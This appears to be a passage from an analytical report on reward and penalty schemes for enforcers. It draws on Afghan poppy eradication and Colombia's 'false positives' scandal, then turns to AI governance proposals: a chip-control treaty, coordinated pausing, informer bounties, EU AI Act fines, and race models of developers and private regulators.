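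Governors could not tell from the maps who owned each field. Ronald Neumann, a former American ambassador, recalled that everyone claimed to know who the big owners were until officials tried to target them. Sharecroppers worked much of the land, and some owners had seized their land and had no documents for it.

The governor's own interests could then decide the matter. In a simplified version, destroying a hectare costs him

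bribe forgone + cost of reaching the field + political cost − payment

Suppose the governor is paid 250 for each hectare destroyed, and sending a tractor costs 50. A landowner near the road offers 500 to be left alone, so destroying his hectare would cost the governor 500 + 50 − 250 = 300. A field in a Taliban-held district would need guards costing 2,000. The sharecropper next door to the landowner can offer only 20, so the governor sends the tractor to his field and gains 180.

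Doubling the payment would not change this order, because every hectare earns the same amount. It would only lead the governor to destroy more hectares, starting with those whose owners have the least to offer him. Growers could also outbid the sponsors, since even when opium was cheap, a hectare of poppy could bring in about ten times the highest reimbursement.

Paying governors only for fields in the target areas would give them a reason to go there. The State Department's counternarcotics bureau had previously paid for hectares anywhere, but it adopted this rule for the 2009–10 season. In April 2014 it went back to paying for every hectare the United Nations had verified.

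### Who lost their crops

Most of the evidence of bribery and favouritism is testimony. SIGAR reports accusations that Sher Mohammad Akhundzada, the governor of Helmand, avoided the areas the interior ministry had selected in 2002 and 2003 and destroyed the crops of political opponents and vulnerable farmers. A former UN official said eradication was almost impossible where the Taliban were strong, so farmers in pro-government districts bore the losses. This account fits the shift of poppy growing into Taliban-held areas. Felbab-Brown argues that under Britain's compensation scheme, local commanders kept the money meant for farmers, took bribes to spare fields, and won the loyalty of the landlords they spared.

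An internal review gives these accounts some support. The American embassy found in 2006 that governors and their staff had diverted even the central force from its priority areas, and sometimes out of the target areas. It also warned that teams achieved less when governors' representatives led them to small, scattered fields that farmers might already have harvested.

Satellite images provide firmer evidence, but only about how much poppy the teams destroyed. In 2007 the central force reported destroying 7,000 hectares, while a joint American and British review found no more than 3,000. SIGAR cites no count of destroyed fields by their owners' wealth or connections. Many people who worked on eradication believe that poor growers bore most of the loss, which is plausible, but nobody has measured their share.

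*Eyes Wide Shut* (Mansfield and Fishstein, 2013) describes local police in parts of Kandahar and Helmand who enforced the law aggressively because they feared losing their salaries and patronage. In other parts of those provinces and in Balkh, farmers alleged that police profited from poppy or grew it themselves.

Traffickers could often avoid punishment. One of them, Haji Lal Jan, bribed officials to move him to another prison and release him, then fled to Pakistan. American courts convicted only five major Afghan traffickers between 2004 and 2009. Brookings' *Afghanistan Trip Report VI* argues that police operations meant for traffickers linked to the Taliban had come to target small farmers indiscriminately.

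Selective enforcement also weakens deterrence, because it can give farmers more reason to find a patron than to plant wheat. UNODC's director claimed that eradication had to destroy 25 per cent of the crop to deter planting, a threshold for which SIGAR found no evidence. Even if he was right, that threshold depends on growers sharing the risk. If half of them are protected, destroying a quarter of the crop leaves the other half with a 50 per cent chance of losing theirs. Long-term fieldwork in Helmand found that where the state had no lasting presence, farmers saw eradication as a random event that they could manage through patronage and bribes.

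The State Department's bureau had evidence that seemed to favour eradication, but the arrival of troops may also explain it. In one part of Helmand, farmers planted 90 per cent less poppy in 2011 within half a kilometre of fields that eradication teams had destroyed in 2010. Thousands of troops had arrived in the meantime. At one site that SIGAR examined in Nad Ali district, poppy fell from 39.6 hectares to 10.1 between 2010 and 2011, before teams had destroyed any there.

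### Balkh's year without poppy

UNODC reported that the northern province of Balkh cut its poppy cultivation from 7,200 hectares in 2005–06 to zero the following season, and recommended Balkh to other provinces as a model of leadership, incentives and security. Pain (2008), who did fieldwork in the province every year from 2006, concludes instead in *Let Them Eat Promises* that the authorities coerced farmers into stopping. The governor, Mohammad Atta, complained in late 2007 that he was still waiting for the development money he had been promised. That money can't have replaced the farmers' income, though the promise of it may have helped him get their agreement.

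Most households in the area were effectively landless, and the end of poppy growing took away work they depended on. Pain reports that wages fell by two-thirds between 2006 and 2008. Villages at the far end of the irrigation canals, which had little water and little political influence, suffered most. In some of them, as many as 90 per cent of working men had left, reportedly mostly for Iran. Landowners upstream were unhappy too, but Pain found little evidence that they might lose their livelihoods.

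The ban wasn't the only cause of this hardship. A harsh winter killed livestock, the rains failed in spring 2008, and grain prices at least doubled. Pain acknowledges this, and his evidence comes mainly from interviews and local prices, without a comparison area that had the same weather but no ban, so he can show who was suffering but not how much of the suffering the ban caused. *Opium Poppy Strikes Back* (Pain, 2011) records that poppy growing returned to the province in 2011.

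### The Good Performers Initiative

The State Department also rewarded whole provinces for cutting poppy. Under its Good Performers Initiative, a province earned $1 million a year for becoming or remaining free of poppy. A province that cut its crop by more than 10 per cent earned $1,000 for each hectare cut beyond that threshold. Up to two provinces a year could also earn $500,000 for exceptional achievements.

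If farmers in one province cut their poppy from 10,000 hectares to 8,000, the province would earn nothing for the first 1,000 hectares of the cut and $1 million for the other 1,000. A province that had never grown poppy would also earn $1 million for continuing to grow none. Paying poppy-free provinces avoided punishing them for having obeyed the law and gave their governors a reason to keep poppy out, but much of the scheme's money bought no additional reduction.

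Governors could also collect payment for reductions they had not caused. *Where Have All the Flowers Gone* (2010) attributes the fall in some provinces less to powerful officials than to the rising price of wheat and farmers' concern about having enough to eat.

If officials measured each cut from the previous year's crop, a province could also earn $4 million by letting poppy rise from 5,000 hectares to 10,000 and then returning to 5,000 the next year. The formula that SIGAR describes includes no deduction for increases, although SIGAR gives no example of a governor who exploited this.

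By August 2014 the initiative had awarded $108 million for more than 221 projects in 33 of Afghanistan's 34 provinces. Much of the money paid for buildings such as schools, clinics and conference centres. Most projects were near provincial capitals, far from the farmers who had given up poppy. Neumann called the initiative a slush fund for governors. State Department officials replied that provincial councils approved the projects and that governors did not receive the money directly.

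In Balkh, the first spending came nearly two years after the ban and went on tractors and farm machinery. These labour-saving machines were of little use to landless people who had lost their work. In Bamikhel, a village area in the eastern province of Nangarhar, the initiative paid for irrigation, and satellite images show poppy on almost all of the irrigated land in 2013 and 2014. A review of the initiative also raised the concern that farmers without poppy might start growing it to qualify for projects (an entry effect).

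In 2014 the State Department announced a new version of the initiative that would concentrate on rural livelihoods. It ended the initiative in 2016, before the new version began, because the Afghan counternarcotics ministry had failed to spend the money already allocated. The department's bureau had admitted in 2015 that it had little data on how the awards affected villages, and did not know whether most farmers realised that projects depended on what they planted. SIGAR found no independent evaluation of the initiative.

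### Colombia's false positives

Colombia's army is a far worse example of what enforcers may do for a reward. After Álvaro Uribe became president in August 2002, soldiers could earn money, holidays, medals and promotion by killing guerrillas. A secret directive of November 2005 set out payments for killing or capturing members of armed groups. In principle the money was for civilian informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some collected it. The directive also let units justify a killing with intelligence produced afterwards. One soldier said a killing earned his unit 15 days' leave, and that soldiers tried to earn it before important holidays.

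Some Colombian soldiers lured civilians to remote places, killed them, planted weapons on their bodies, and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these cases *false positives*. The victims were typically petty criminals, homeless or mentally ill people, and others on the margins of society who had few people to protect them. The UN human rights office estimates that soldiers may have killed as many as 5,000 civilians this way.

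Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, studied 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010, using a database that a Jesuit organisation compiles from news reports and local sources, including clergy. Its count is conservative, at 1,513 victims between 1988 and 2011. The average municipality had 0.010 incidents a year before 2003, 0.132 while the rewards were in force from 2003 to 2008, and 0.007 afterwards. Deaths of actual rebels fell from 1.27 to 0.87 a year when the rewards began, so heavier fighting does not explain the murders.

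A national increase could have had other causes, so Acemoglu and colleagues looked at where it was largest. They expected more false positives under colonels than under generals, because promotion from colonel to general is the hardest step in an officer's career. They also expected more where courts were weak. They measured this weakness by the share of complaints against public officials between 1995 and 1999 that concerned the judiciary. They used difference-in-differences, the method used in the Colombian coca studies, to compare municipalities before, during and after the rewards.

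Both predictions held while the rewards were in force, with no sign of either pattern in the year before or after. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that there would have been 76 fewer incidents out of 750 (about 10 per cent) if no municipality had had such complaints against its courts, and 52 fewer (about 7 per cent) if generals had commanded every brigade. Either change would have altered the number of real rebels killed by about 2 per cent at most.

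These effects are small compared with a thirteenfold increase, because comparing municipalities can't measure what the rewards did everywhere at once. The case that the rewards caused most of the killings therefore depends on the timing, the directives and soldiers' testimony.

The result for courts is more robust than the result for colonels. Allowing each municipality its own trend shrank the estimate for colonels by about 30 to 50 per cent, and it was no longer statistically significant in some versions. Even if colonels had less control over their troops, that is unlikely to be the main explanation for their result, because the share of brigades they led doubled after 2008, from 22 to 44 per cent, while false positives almost disappeared.

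Local prosecutors are the first to investigate a combat death, and judges hear the evidence if someone alleges murder. Where these officials are corrupt or ineffective, they may fail to protect witnesses or to notice, for example, that a dead man's gun was never fired. Philip Alston, a UN investigator, cited estimates that as many as 98.5 per cent of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished.

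The rewards may have made the courts worse. In areas under colonels, the judiciary's share of complaints rose by about 1.5 percentage points relative to other areas, against a national average of 7 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues treat this result with caution because, with outliers included, the two groups of areas were already diverging in 2002. They also found no fall in guerrilla attacks where colonels were in charge, and the army attacked armed groups less often there.

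The rewards ended after the press revealed in 2008 that the army had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, a town near Bogotá. The government changed the directives, dismissed senior officers, and created a special unit of prosecutors, all at about the same time, so nobody can separate the effect of losing the reward from the effect of fearing punishment.

### When only one task earns a reward

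The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the general problem in 1991. If an employer can measure one of a worker's tasks but not another that also matters, and more effort on one makes the other harder, rewarding the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one.

Suppose an official puts effort a into destroying hectares, which his sponsor counts, and effort b into finding the right fields, which it can't observe. He earns s for each unit of a, and his sense of duty makes each unit of b worth 6 to him. His effort costs him

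½a² + ½b² + ½ab

The last term makes each task more tiring when he is also working on the other. If he does some of both, his best choice satisfies

a + ½b = s and ½a + b = 6

Without a reward, the enforcer puts 6 units of effort into finding the right fields and none into destroying them. If the reward, s, is 6, he puts 4 units into each task. Doubling s to 12 triples his effort on destruction, which the sponsor can see, to 12 units, but he stops trying to find the right fields, which the sponsor can't see. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can be better than a strong reward when important tasks are hard to measure.

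The Good Performers Initiative measured poppy fields but not the drug trade. UNODC declared the northern province of Takhar poppy-free in 2008, but another UNODC report described Takhar in 2009 as a major centre for processing and moving opium and heroin.

In Colombia, the problem went beyond neglect, because soldiers could raise their score by committing murder. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to include this. In the simplest case, where the two kinds of effort do not affect each other's cost, an officer's effort on false positives is

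α × π × s / c

Here s is the size of the reward, π is how much he cares about it, and c reflects how burdensome the effort is to him. The term α, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which he can pass off a murder as a combat death. A colonel hoping for promotion has a high π, and weak courts raise α. Doubling the reward doubles the effort he puts into murder, unless better courts also halve α. If α is zero, even a very large reward gives him no reason to kill civilians.

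Police in the Philippines had a similar incentive. An officer told Amnesty International that his unit earned between 8,000 and 15,000 pesos ($161 to $302) for each suspect killed in an "encounter" and nothing for an arrest. The risk of abuse is greatest when the same people identify offenders, deal with them and report the result. A private AI regulator might do all three while earning a bounty for each violation.

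### Checking the enforcers

Independent verification reduced false counting in Afghanistan, but only after several years. Nobody outside the Afghan government checked its eradication figures before 2005. UN surveyors then often arrived after the campaign, when farmers had cleared many of the fields. A former British contractor told SIGAR that images from 2005 suggested teams had destroyed less than half of what they claimed, but that the head of the British embassy's drugs team rejected the analysis because he wanted big numbers.

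By 2008, better satellite images and tracking devices on tractors had resolved many of these problems, but verification was expensive. The State Department allocated $13 million between 2010 and 2012 to work that included verification. Reimbursing governors for all 9,672 hectares they destroyed in 2012, at $250 per hectare, would have cost about $2.4 million.

The improvement also depended on foreign forces. After they withdrew, officials in Badakhshan claimed to have destroyed between a quarter and a half of the province's poppy each year from 2013 to 2015, a figure one report called "almost inconceivable". Even an accurate count would not have made the choice of fields fair, because inspectors can verify how much poppy was destroyed regardless of who owned the land.

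Choosing fields by lottery would address that problem. Suppose there are 100 fields of equal size, 40 of the owners are protected, and the governor must destroy 10 fields. If he chooses which ones, the other 60 owners each face a one in six chance of losing their crop. If officials instead draw the 10 fields from a satellite map in public, every owner faces a one in ten chance, and the governor has no exemption to sell. The draw could cover only areas with roads and markets, which would spare growers who have no other way to earn a living.

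SIGAR describes no eradication campaign that used a lottery, so this remedy has no track record in Afghanistan. A team could still take a bribe to spare a listed field, though inspectors could detect this by checking whether the poppy there was gone. A lottery also can't help where the Taliban keep the teams out.

Penalties for false reports work best alongside verification because, as in Becker's model, the fine must be heavier when detection is less likely. Suppose a governor claims 250 for a hectare he never destroyed, and loses the payment if inspectors find out. If they catch 20 per cent of false claims, the fine must exceed 1,000 to deter him, but if they catch half, a fine just above 250 is enough. A heavy fine also gives him a reason to bribe the inspectors. Some Colombian officers corrupted or obstructed the courts that should have investigated them.

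Afghanistan's central force faced no obvious penalty for more than doubling its figures in 2007, and it operated for two more seasons. Colombia eventually took false reports more seriously. By early 2014, 4,262 members of its armed forces, including 401 officers, were under investigation over false positives, though prosecutions were slow.

A commander who questions high kill counts can act faster than a court. When General Jorge Salgado took over the army's 11th Brigade, he investigated its unusually large number of reported kills and dismissed a colonel who later confessed to 57 false positives. The brigade's reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60.

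## Proposals and models for AI developers

Some proposals for AI would also pay enforcers, such as informers who collect part of a fine or private regulators who earn a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Others would buy chips, fine developers, or make them stop work when a model fails a safety test. Few of these schemes exist yet, so the evidence comes mostly from their drafts and from mathematical models of how developers might respond.

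### A treaty to control AI chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the most advanced AI development, has published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the treaty to agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons.

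Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the treaty would limit the computing used for training. Governments would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Better algorithms could produce a more dangerous model from the same number of operations, so governments would also restrict research into them.

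To enforce these limits, governments would monitor every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A hidden cluster of that size could reach 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models, but only in facilities open to inspection. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters would have to move them.

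The treaty text gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate all these clusters. An appendix allows two years for clusters with fewer than 100 chips. This is more realistic, because satellites and electricity records reveal a cluster of 10,000 chips but not a cluster of 50.

Payment would help with small clusters of chips. Governments could buy the chips, or subsidise electricity for owners who move them into a monitored facility. They could also buy broken chips at a lower price and destroy them, so that nobody repairs them for secret use. In the United States, the government could seize chips under its power to take private property for public purposes, but would have to compensate the owners.

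Scher and colleagues also propose monitoring chip factories, so that owners couldn't easily replace the chips they sold, as gun owners could after buy-backs in American cities. Smuggled chips are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If governments bought chips without checking where they came from, smugglers would have a guaranteed buyer, but if governments refused to pay for smuggled chips, holders would have a reason to hide them.

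For researchers, the draft relies mainly on penalties, which each government would have to make severe enough to deter banned research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. They also see a role for payment, citing a centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. Such payments restrain researchers only while the salaries continue.

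Anyone who reported a violation would receive protection from retaliation and, if necessary, asylum for themselves and their family. Confidentiality agreements could not stop them from speaking. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could also pay informers, but warn that others might see this as paying citizens to betray their countries.

The coalition could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. The council that approves these inspections would start with only the United States and China and decide by consensus, so as drafted, either could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would still have its intelligence services and could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. Countries outside the council would have no veto, so the treaty could lead to selective enforcement against weaker states.

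In the 2026 version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect other countries to join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, with economic sanctions for some that refuse. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher describes a similar bargain under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons could still use nuclear power. Giving better terms to countries with advanced projects would create an entry effect, which could be avoided by offering every member the same benefits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

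### Pausing after a failed test

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a less drastic scheme that would start only if a test revealed a sufficiently dangerous capability. The developer would stop training and releasing that model and similar ones, restrict access to similar models already in use, and hold back related research. It would also alert its competitors, directly or through a third party, and they would pause their own work on similar models. Work would resume only after the developers had analysed the capability and taken adequate precautions.

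Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement to do so. They could also let a single auditor test all their models, and pause if any model failed. Finally, a law could require both the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett consider antitrust law one of the main obstacles, because agreements between competitors to delay their products may violate it.

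A coordinated pause reduces how much a developer loses by admitting that its model is dangerous. Suppose a company would lose 100 from a three-month pause if its competitors carried on, but only 30 if they stopped as well. Coordination would make the company more willing to report a dangerous result, but it would still lose 30, so if it runs its own tests, it has a reason to make them easy to pass.

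A shared auditor would have less reason to do this if developers couldn't replace it after an unwelcome result. The auditor would also need a clear definition of failure, but Alaga and Schuett don't set a threshold for dangerous capabilities. They cite a survey in which 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause after finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey shows support for the principle, but not that companies would pause when it cost them money.

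### Paying informers

A large AI project is hard to keep secret because many people know about it. If each of 200 employees has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the probability that nobody does is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. With five employees, it is about 95 per cent. A reward could make each person more likely to report, but it would have much less effect on a project small enough to be staffed by friends.

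In 2025 the American senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report chip smuggling. As introduced, the bill would give informers between 10 and 30 per cent of any fine the government collects because of their report, and would protect them from retaliation.

A reward tied to the size of the fine can encourage an informer to wait while the crime continues. Suppose someone could collect $5 million by reporting a smuggler now, or $10 million by waiting a year while the smuggler makes more shipments. Waiting pays more on average unless there is at least an even chance that someone else will report the smuggler first or that the smuggler will run out of money. The government could reduce this problem by cutting the reward for people who delay.

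The website Extinction Bounties advocates much larger rewards. It proposes that the first person to expose prohibited AI development should receive the entire fine. The fine would match the potential harm, which for a threat to human survival could exceed all the money in the world. Developers would have to insure against these fines, and insurers would then want to audit them closely and would raise premiums for companies that took risks.

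Becker recognised in his model of deterrence that fines are limited by what offenders can pay. Insurance could help to deter companies that are too poor to pay a heavy fine, but insurers have limited money too. If a company has 10 billion, its insurer has 50 billion and the fine is 1,000 billion, together they can pay only 6 per cent of it. The premium would reflect what the insurer could lose rather than the full harm to the public.

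The site also suggests leaving the definition of a violation "a little fuzzy". This would make it hard for insurers to calculate premiums, and would encourage people to submit doubtful reports hoping for an enormous reward. Curl's maintainers received many such reports when the rewards were much smaller. An employee could also encourage colleagues to break the rules and then report them, so the law would have to deny the reward to anyone who instigated the violation.

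### Penalties in law

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models for breaking the EU's AI Act. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

The Act requires providers to document their models. For models that pose "systemic risk", they must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching these duties, or for refusing to hand over information or give access to a model for testing.

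Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. A fine by early October 2026, two months after the Commission gained the power to impose one, would have been unusually quick. Companies whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

If a company with €10 billion in turnover could gain €60 million by releasing a model without proper tests, a €300 million fine would deter it only if the chance of being fined was above 20 per cent. The Commission would need enough technical expertise to recognise poor tests.

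Illinois has passed audit requirements for AI developers. The value of an audit depends on whether the auditor has a reason to look for problems. Companies may prefer to pay auditors who are likely to approve their models, just as the owners of Afghan poppy fields preferred officials they could bribe.

### Developers who reward or punish each other

AI companies could also police their competitors. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models this in a race between two firms to develop a valuable technology. A firm that takes precautions moves at a speed of 1, while a firm that skips them moves at a higher speed, s. The first to finish wins a prize, and firms that finish together share it. If the winner skipped precautions, a disaster occurs with probability p and the winner loses everything.

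The model measures earnings per round, so a firm gains more by winning sooner. Suppose the prize is worth 100 a round to a safe winner, s is 1.5 and p is 0.6. Two safe firms earn 50 each. An unsafe firm always beats a safe one and earns an average of 0.4 × 1.5 × 100 = 60. Two unsafe firms share the prize and earn an average of 30 each. These figures leave out two small amounts, the cost of precautions and the income from products sold during the race.

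| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Firm is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

Each firm earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, but together they would both do better if they were safe. To find when this conflict occurs, let V be the value of the prize per round. Two safe firms earn more than two unsafe ones when

½V > ½(1 − p)sV, or p > 1 − 1/s

Han and colleagues assume that firms in a large population tend to copy competitors who earn more. Safety then becomes common without any incentive if it pays better on average against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe:

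½V + 0 > (1 − p)sV + ½(1 − p)sV, or p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s at 1.5, the two thresholds are disaster risks of 33 and 78 per cent. Between these thresholds, firms would be better off if they were all safe, but most become unsafe. Below 33 per cent, firms gain more from the extra speed than they lose from the risk.

### When punishment helps

A safe firm in the model can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. Doing so also slows the firm that punishes. Suppose both lose k in speed, the race takes W steps, and k is smaller than s. The unsafe firm still wins, but now takes n rounds, where n = (W − k) / (s − k). Punishing firms can spread when

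p > 1 − 1 / (s + 2W/n)

If W is 100 and both firms lose 1 unit of speed, the unsafe firm's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5. It finishes in 198 rounds instead of about 67, which greatly reduces its earnings per round. The threshold for safety falls from 78 per cent to about 60 per cent. If the punishment is strong enough to stop both firms, the threshold falls to 33 per cent, so punishment can overcome the conflict throughout the range where it exists.

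In the model, a firm that punishes its rival by cutting the rival's speed by 1 also reduces its own speed to zero. A real company would struggle to explain to its investors why it had given up the race. Punishment works best when it slows the punisher only a little and the unsafe firm a lot.

The gains from punishment may not last. Once unsafe firms are rare, safe firms that never punish earn as much as those that do, so the willingness to punish can disappear. Unsafe firms can then return and beat the safe ones.

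Highly effective punishment can also push firms to act safely when they would all earn more by taking risks. If the disaster risk is only 20 per cent, for example, two unsafe firms earn 60 each a round, while two safe firms earn 50. Now suppose a safe firm can reduce its own speed from 1 to 0.9 to cut an unsafe rival's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. The safe firm wins and earns about 90 a round, so others copy it. Once all the firms are safe, they earn 50 each instead of 60, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

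### When rewards help

A safe firm can instead reward a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff, which speeds up the rival and slows the firm that helps. If the rival gains speed u and the helper loses speed v, rewarding firms can spread when

p > 1 − (1 + u − v) / (3s)

Rewards therefore help only if u is greater than v. In one case that Han and colleagues examine, u is 3 and v is 1.5, which lowers the threshold from 78 to 44 per cent when s is 1.5. The firms help each other so much that being safe slows them down far less.

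But a safe firm can accept this help without giving any in return and earn more than the firm that helped it, so rewarding firms remain rare. They still make safety more common, because they can replace unsafe firms before safe firms that give no rewards replace them. Han and colleagues find that rewards outperform punishment only when they slow the giver a fair amount but speed up the rival by much more. Over most of the range where firms need an incentive, punishment reduces unsafe behaviour at least as much as rewards do.

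Rewards have an advantage when the risk of disaster is low. But firms that accept rewards without giving them soon replace those that give them, and firms that choose the riskier, more profitable option then replace the safe ones. Punishment can prevent this. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and punishment when there is good evidence that it is high.

This recommendation treats a delay to useful technology as the main danger of choosing the wrong incentive. But if the risk turns out to be high, weak rewards could fail to stop developers from acting unsafely. A government that considers a disaster much worse than a delay could reasonably choose punishment even when it doesn't know how high the risk is.

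### Paying private regulators

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield suggested in 2019 that governments could license private regulators and require AI companies to hire them. The regulators would compete to find better ways of meeting the government's targets. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the race model to study how the government should pay these regulators.

In one model, a regulator can spend 1 unit on good tools and staff, which gives it a 60 per cent chance of catching an unsafe firm, or spend nothing and catch nobody. Firms see the regulator's choice before deciding whether to be safe. A firm that is caught must slow down to half the speed of a safe firm, but still has a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival.

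With the same risk and speeds as in the earlier race, an unsafe firm facing a safe rival would earn an average of 60 if nobody were watching. A regulator that has invested reduces this to about 44, of which 24 comes from when the firm escapes detection (0.4 × 0.4 × 1.5 × 100) and 20 from when the regulator catches it (0.6 × ⅓ × 100). The firm could earn 50 by being safe, so it takes precautions.

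One way to pay the regulator is with a bounty for catching an unsafe firm. Another is with what Bova and colleagues call a *vigilant incentive*, a payment the regulator receives automatically but loses if it misses a violation. The table shows what the regulator earns under each method if the payment is 2 and investing costs 1.

| What firms do | Bounty: regulator invests | Bounty: regulator doesn't invest | Vigilant: regulator invests | Vigilant: regulator doesn't invest |
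|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | 0.20 | 0 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator invests | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If all firms are unsafe, the bounty gives a regulator an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the regulator earns 0.2 after its investment of 1. But firms notice the investment and become safe. The regulator then has nobody to catch and loses 1, so it stops investing, and firms become unsafe again when they see this. The bounty fails because it pays the regulator for finding violations but not for preventing them.

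Under the vigilant incentive, a regulator that invests earns 1 when firms respond by becoming safe. If it stops investing, the firms become unsafe, it misses their violations and it loses the payment. It therefore has a reason to keep investing. In general, the payment must satisfy

g > c / (1 − l²)

Here g is the payment, c is the extra cost of being a good regulator, and l is the chance that a poor regulator catches an unsafe firm. If c is 1 and l is 0, any payment above 1 is enough. If c is still 1 but a poor regulator catches half of unsafe firms, the payment must exceed 1.33.

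Vigilant payments do not always work. If firms are safe whatever the regulator does, the regulator can save money by not investing and still collect the payment. Some firms may then become unsafe. If all firms are already unsafe and do not respond to inspection, even a good regulator will often miss violations and lose its payment. In the simulations, many but not all regulators invest when firms need an incentive to be safe.

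### How far the bounty result goes

Bova and colleagues set the bounty at 1.2 in their main simulations, so a regulator that invests expects to earn 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 even if every firm is unsafe, which is less than its cost of 1. Regulators in these simulations therefore can't invest profitably at first and then give up after firms improve, which would require a bounty above 1.67. The separate mathematical argument still holds for larger bounties, because a regulator earns nothing from them when every firm is safe.

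The argument depends heavily on firms being able to see how hard the regulator is looking for violations. If they can't, and the bounty is 10, a regulator breaks even when 17 per cent of firms are unsafe, since 0.17 × 0.6 × 10 is about 1. Regulators could keep investing because they would still expect to find some violations. A large bounty with surprise inspections might work reasonably well, but only if some firms kept breaking the rules.

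Bova and colleagues also warn that regulators might invent or exaggerate violations to earn a bounty, as soldiers in Colombia invented combat deaths to earn rewards. A ratings system that favours regulators who catch many firms could create the same incentive without cash payments.

The vigilant incentive has a different weakness, because the government has to discover what the regulator missed. The model assumes that it always does. If the government discovers a missed violation with probability m, a regulator that doesn't invest keeps the payment the rest of the time. Investing is better only when

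g − 1 > (1 − m)g, or g > 1 / m

A payment of 2 is then enough only if the government finds more than half of the missed violations. If it finds 20 per cent, it must pay more than 5. A government that could find most violations itself would have less need for private regulators, though it might learn of some violations after an accident. The model also omits companies bribing regulators or offering them future jobs.

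Bova and colleagues find that a government regulator with the same detection rate would prevent more unsafe behaviour than the private market. They still prefer the market in many cases because private regulators stop investing when they can't change firms' behaviour, whereas the government regulator would keep punishing firms even when the risks were worth taking.

### Harm to people outside the race

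Both models can favour dangerous behaviour because, in their basic versions, a disaster harms only the developers. In an illustrative example for language models, Bova and colleagues assume that skipping precautions makes development four times as fast and carries a 50 per cent risk of disaster. Precautions are favoured here only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/4, or 75 per cent. Because the assumed risk is lower, they conclude that regulation would mostly slow useful innovation.

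That conclusion can change quickly if a disaster harms anyone else. Let h be the harm to outsiders as a share of the prize. Since the race finishes four times as fast, being safe is better when

4 × (0.5 − 0.5h) < 1, or h > 0.5

Precautions would therefore be justified if a disaster's harm to the public exceeded half the value of the prize. Bova and colleagues test a version that includes harm to outsiders and find a much stronger case for regulation. When the harm is large enough, they no longer consider over-regulation an important concern.

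The models hold the number of firms fixed, so they can't be used to test for an entry effect or displacement. They also assume that firms imitate successful competitors, which may be a poor description of a few large companies with their own long-term plans.

Han, Bova and other researchers have since worked on models that include the public. In *Do LLMs Trust AI Regulation?* (2025), Alessio Buscemi and colleagues had large language models play the parts of developers, regulators and users. The language models were less trusting and less cooperative than the theory predicted, and the results depended partly on which language model the researchers used. The simulation is a useful check on the theory but cannot replace evidence from real companies and regulators.

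## Whether the lessons carry over to AI capabilities and data

No scheme has yet paid an AI developer to abandon a dangerous capability, so any forecast of how one would work relies on analogy with schemes for coca, guns, waste gas and uranium. How far the analogy holds depends on four questions. Can a sponsor fix the baseline before developers learn of the offer? Can someone build the capability cheaply in order to sell it? Can anyone verify that a developer has given it up for good? Will enforcement reach every holder, or only those who are easy to see and disclose what they have?

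AI is easier to control than coca in that only a few companies train the most advanced ("frontier") models, and they depend on expensive chips that governments can trace. It is harder to control in that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can copy them like any other file, and other developers can rebuild a given capability more cheaply each year.

### A baseline for a growing industry

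Colombia announced help for coca growers in 2014, years before it had a list of who qualified. A government could avoid this mistake by listing existing AI models before it offers money to give them up. As part of ordinary safety paperwork, it could ask developers for a fingerprint of each model (a short code calculated from the weights). If it later made an offer, it could pay only for the listed models. A developer who expected an offer might register many slight variants of one model, so the payment would have to depend on the computing used to train the original.

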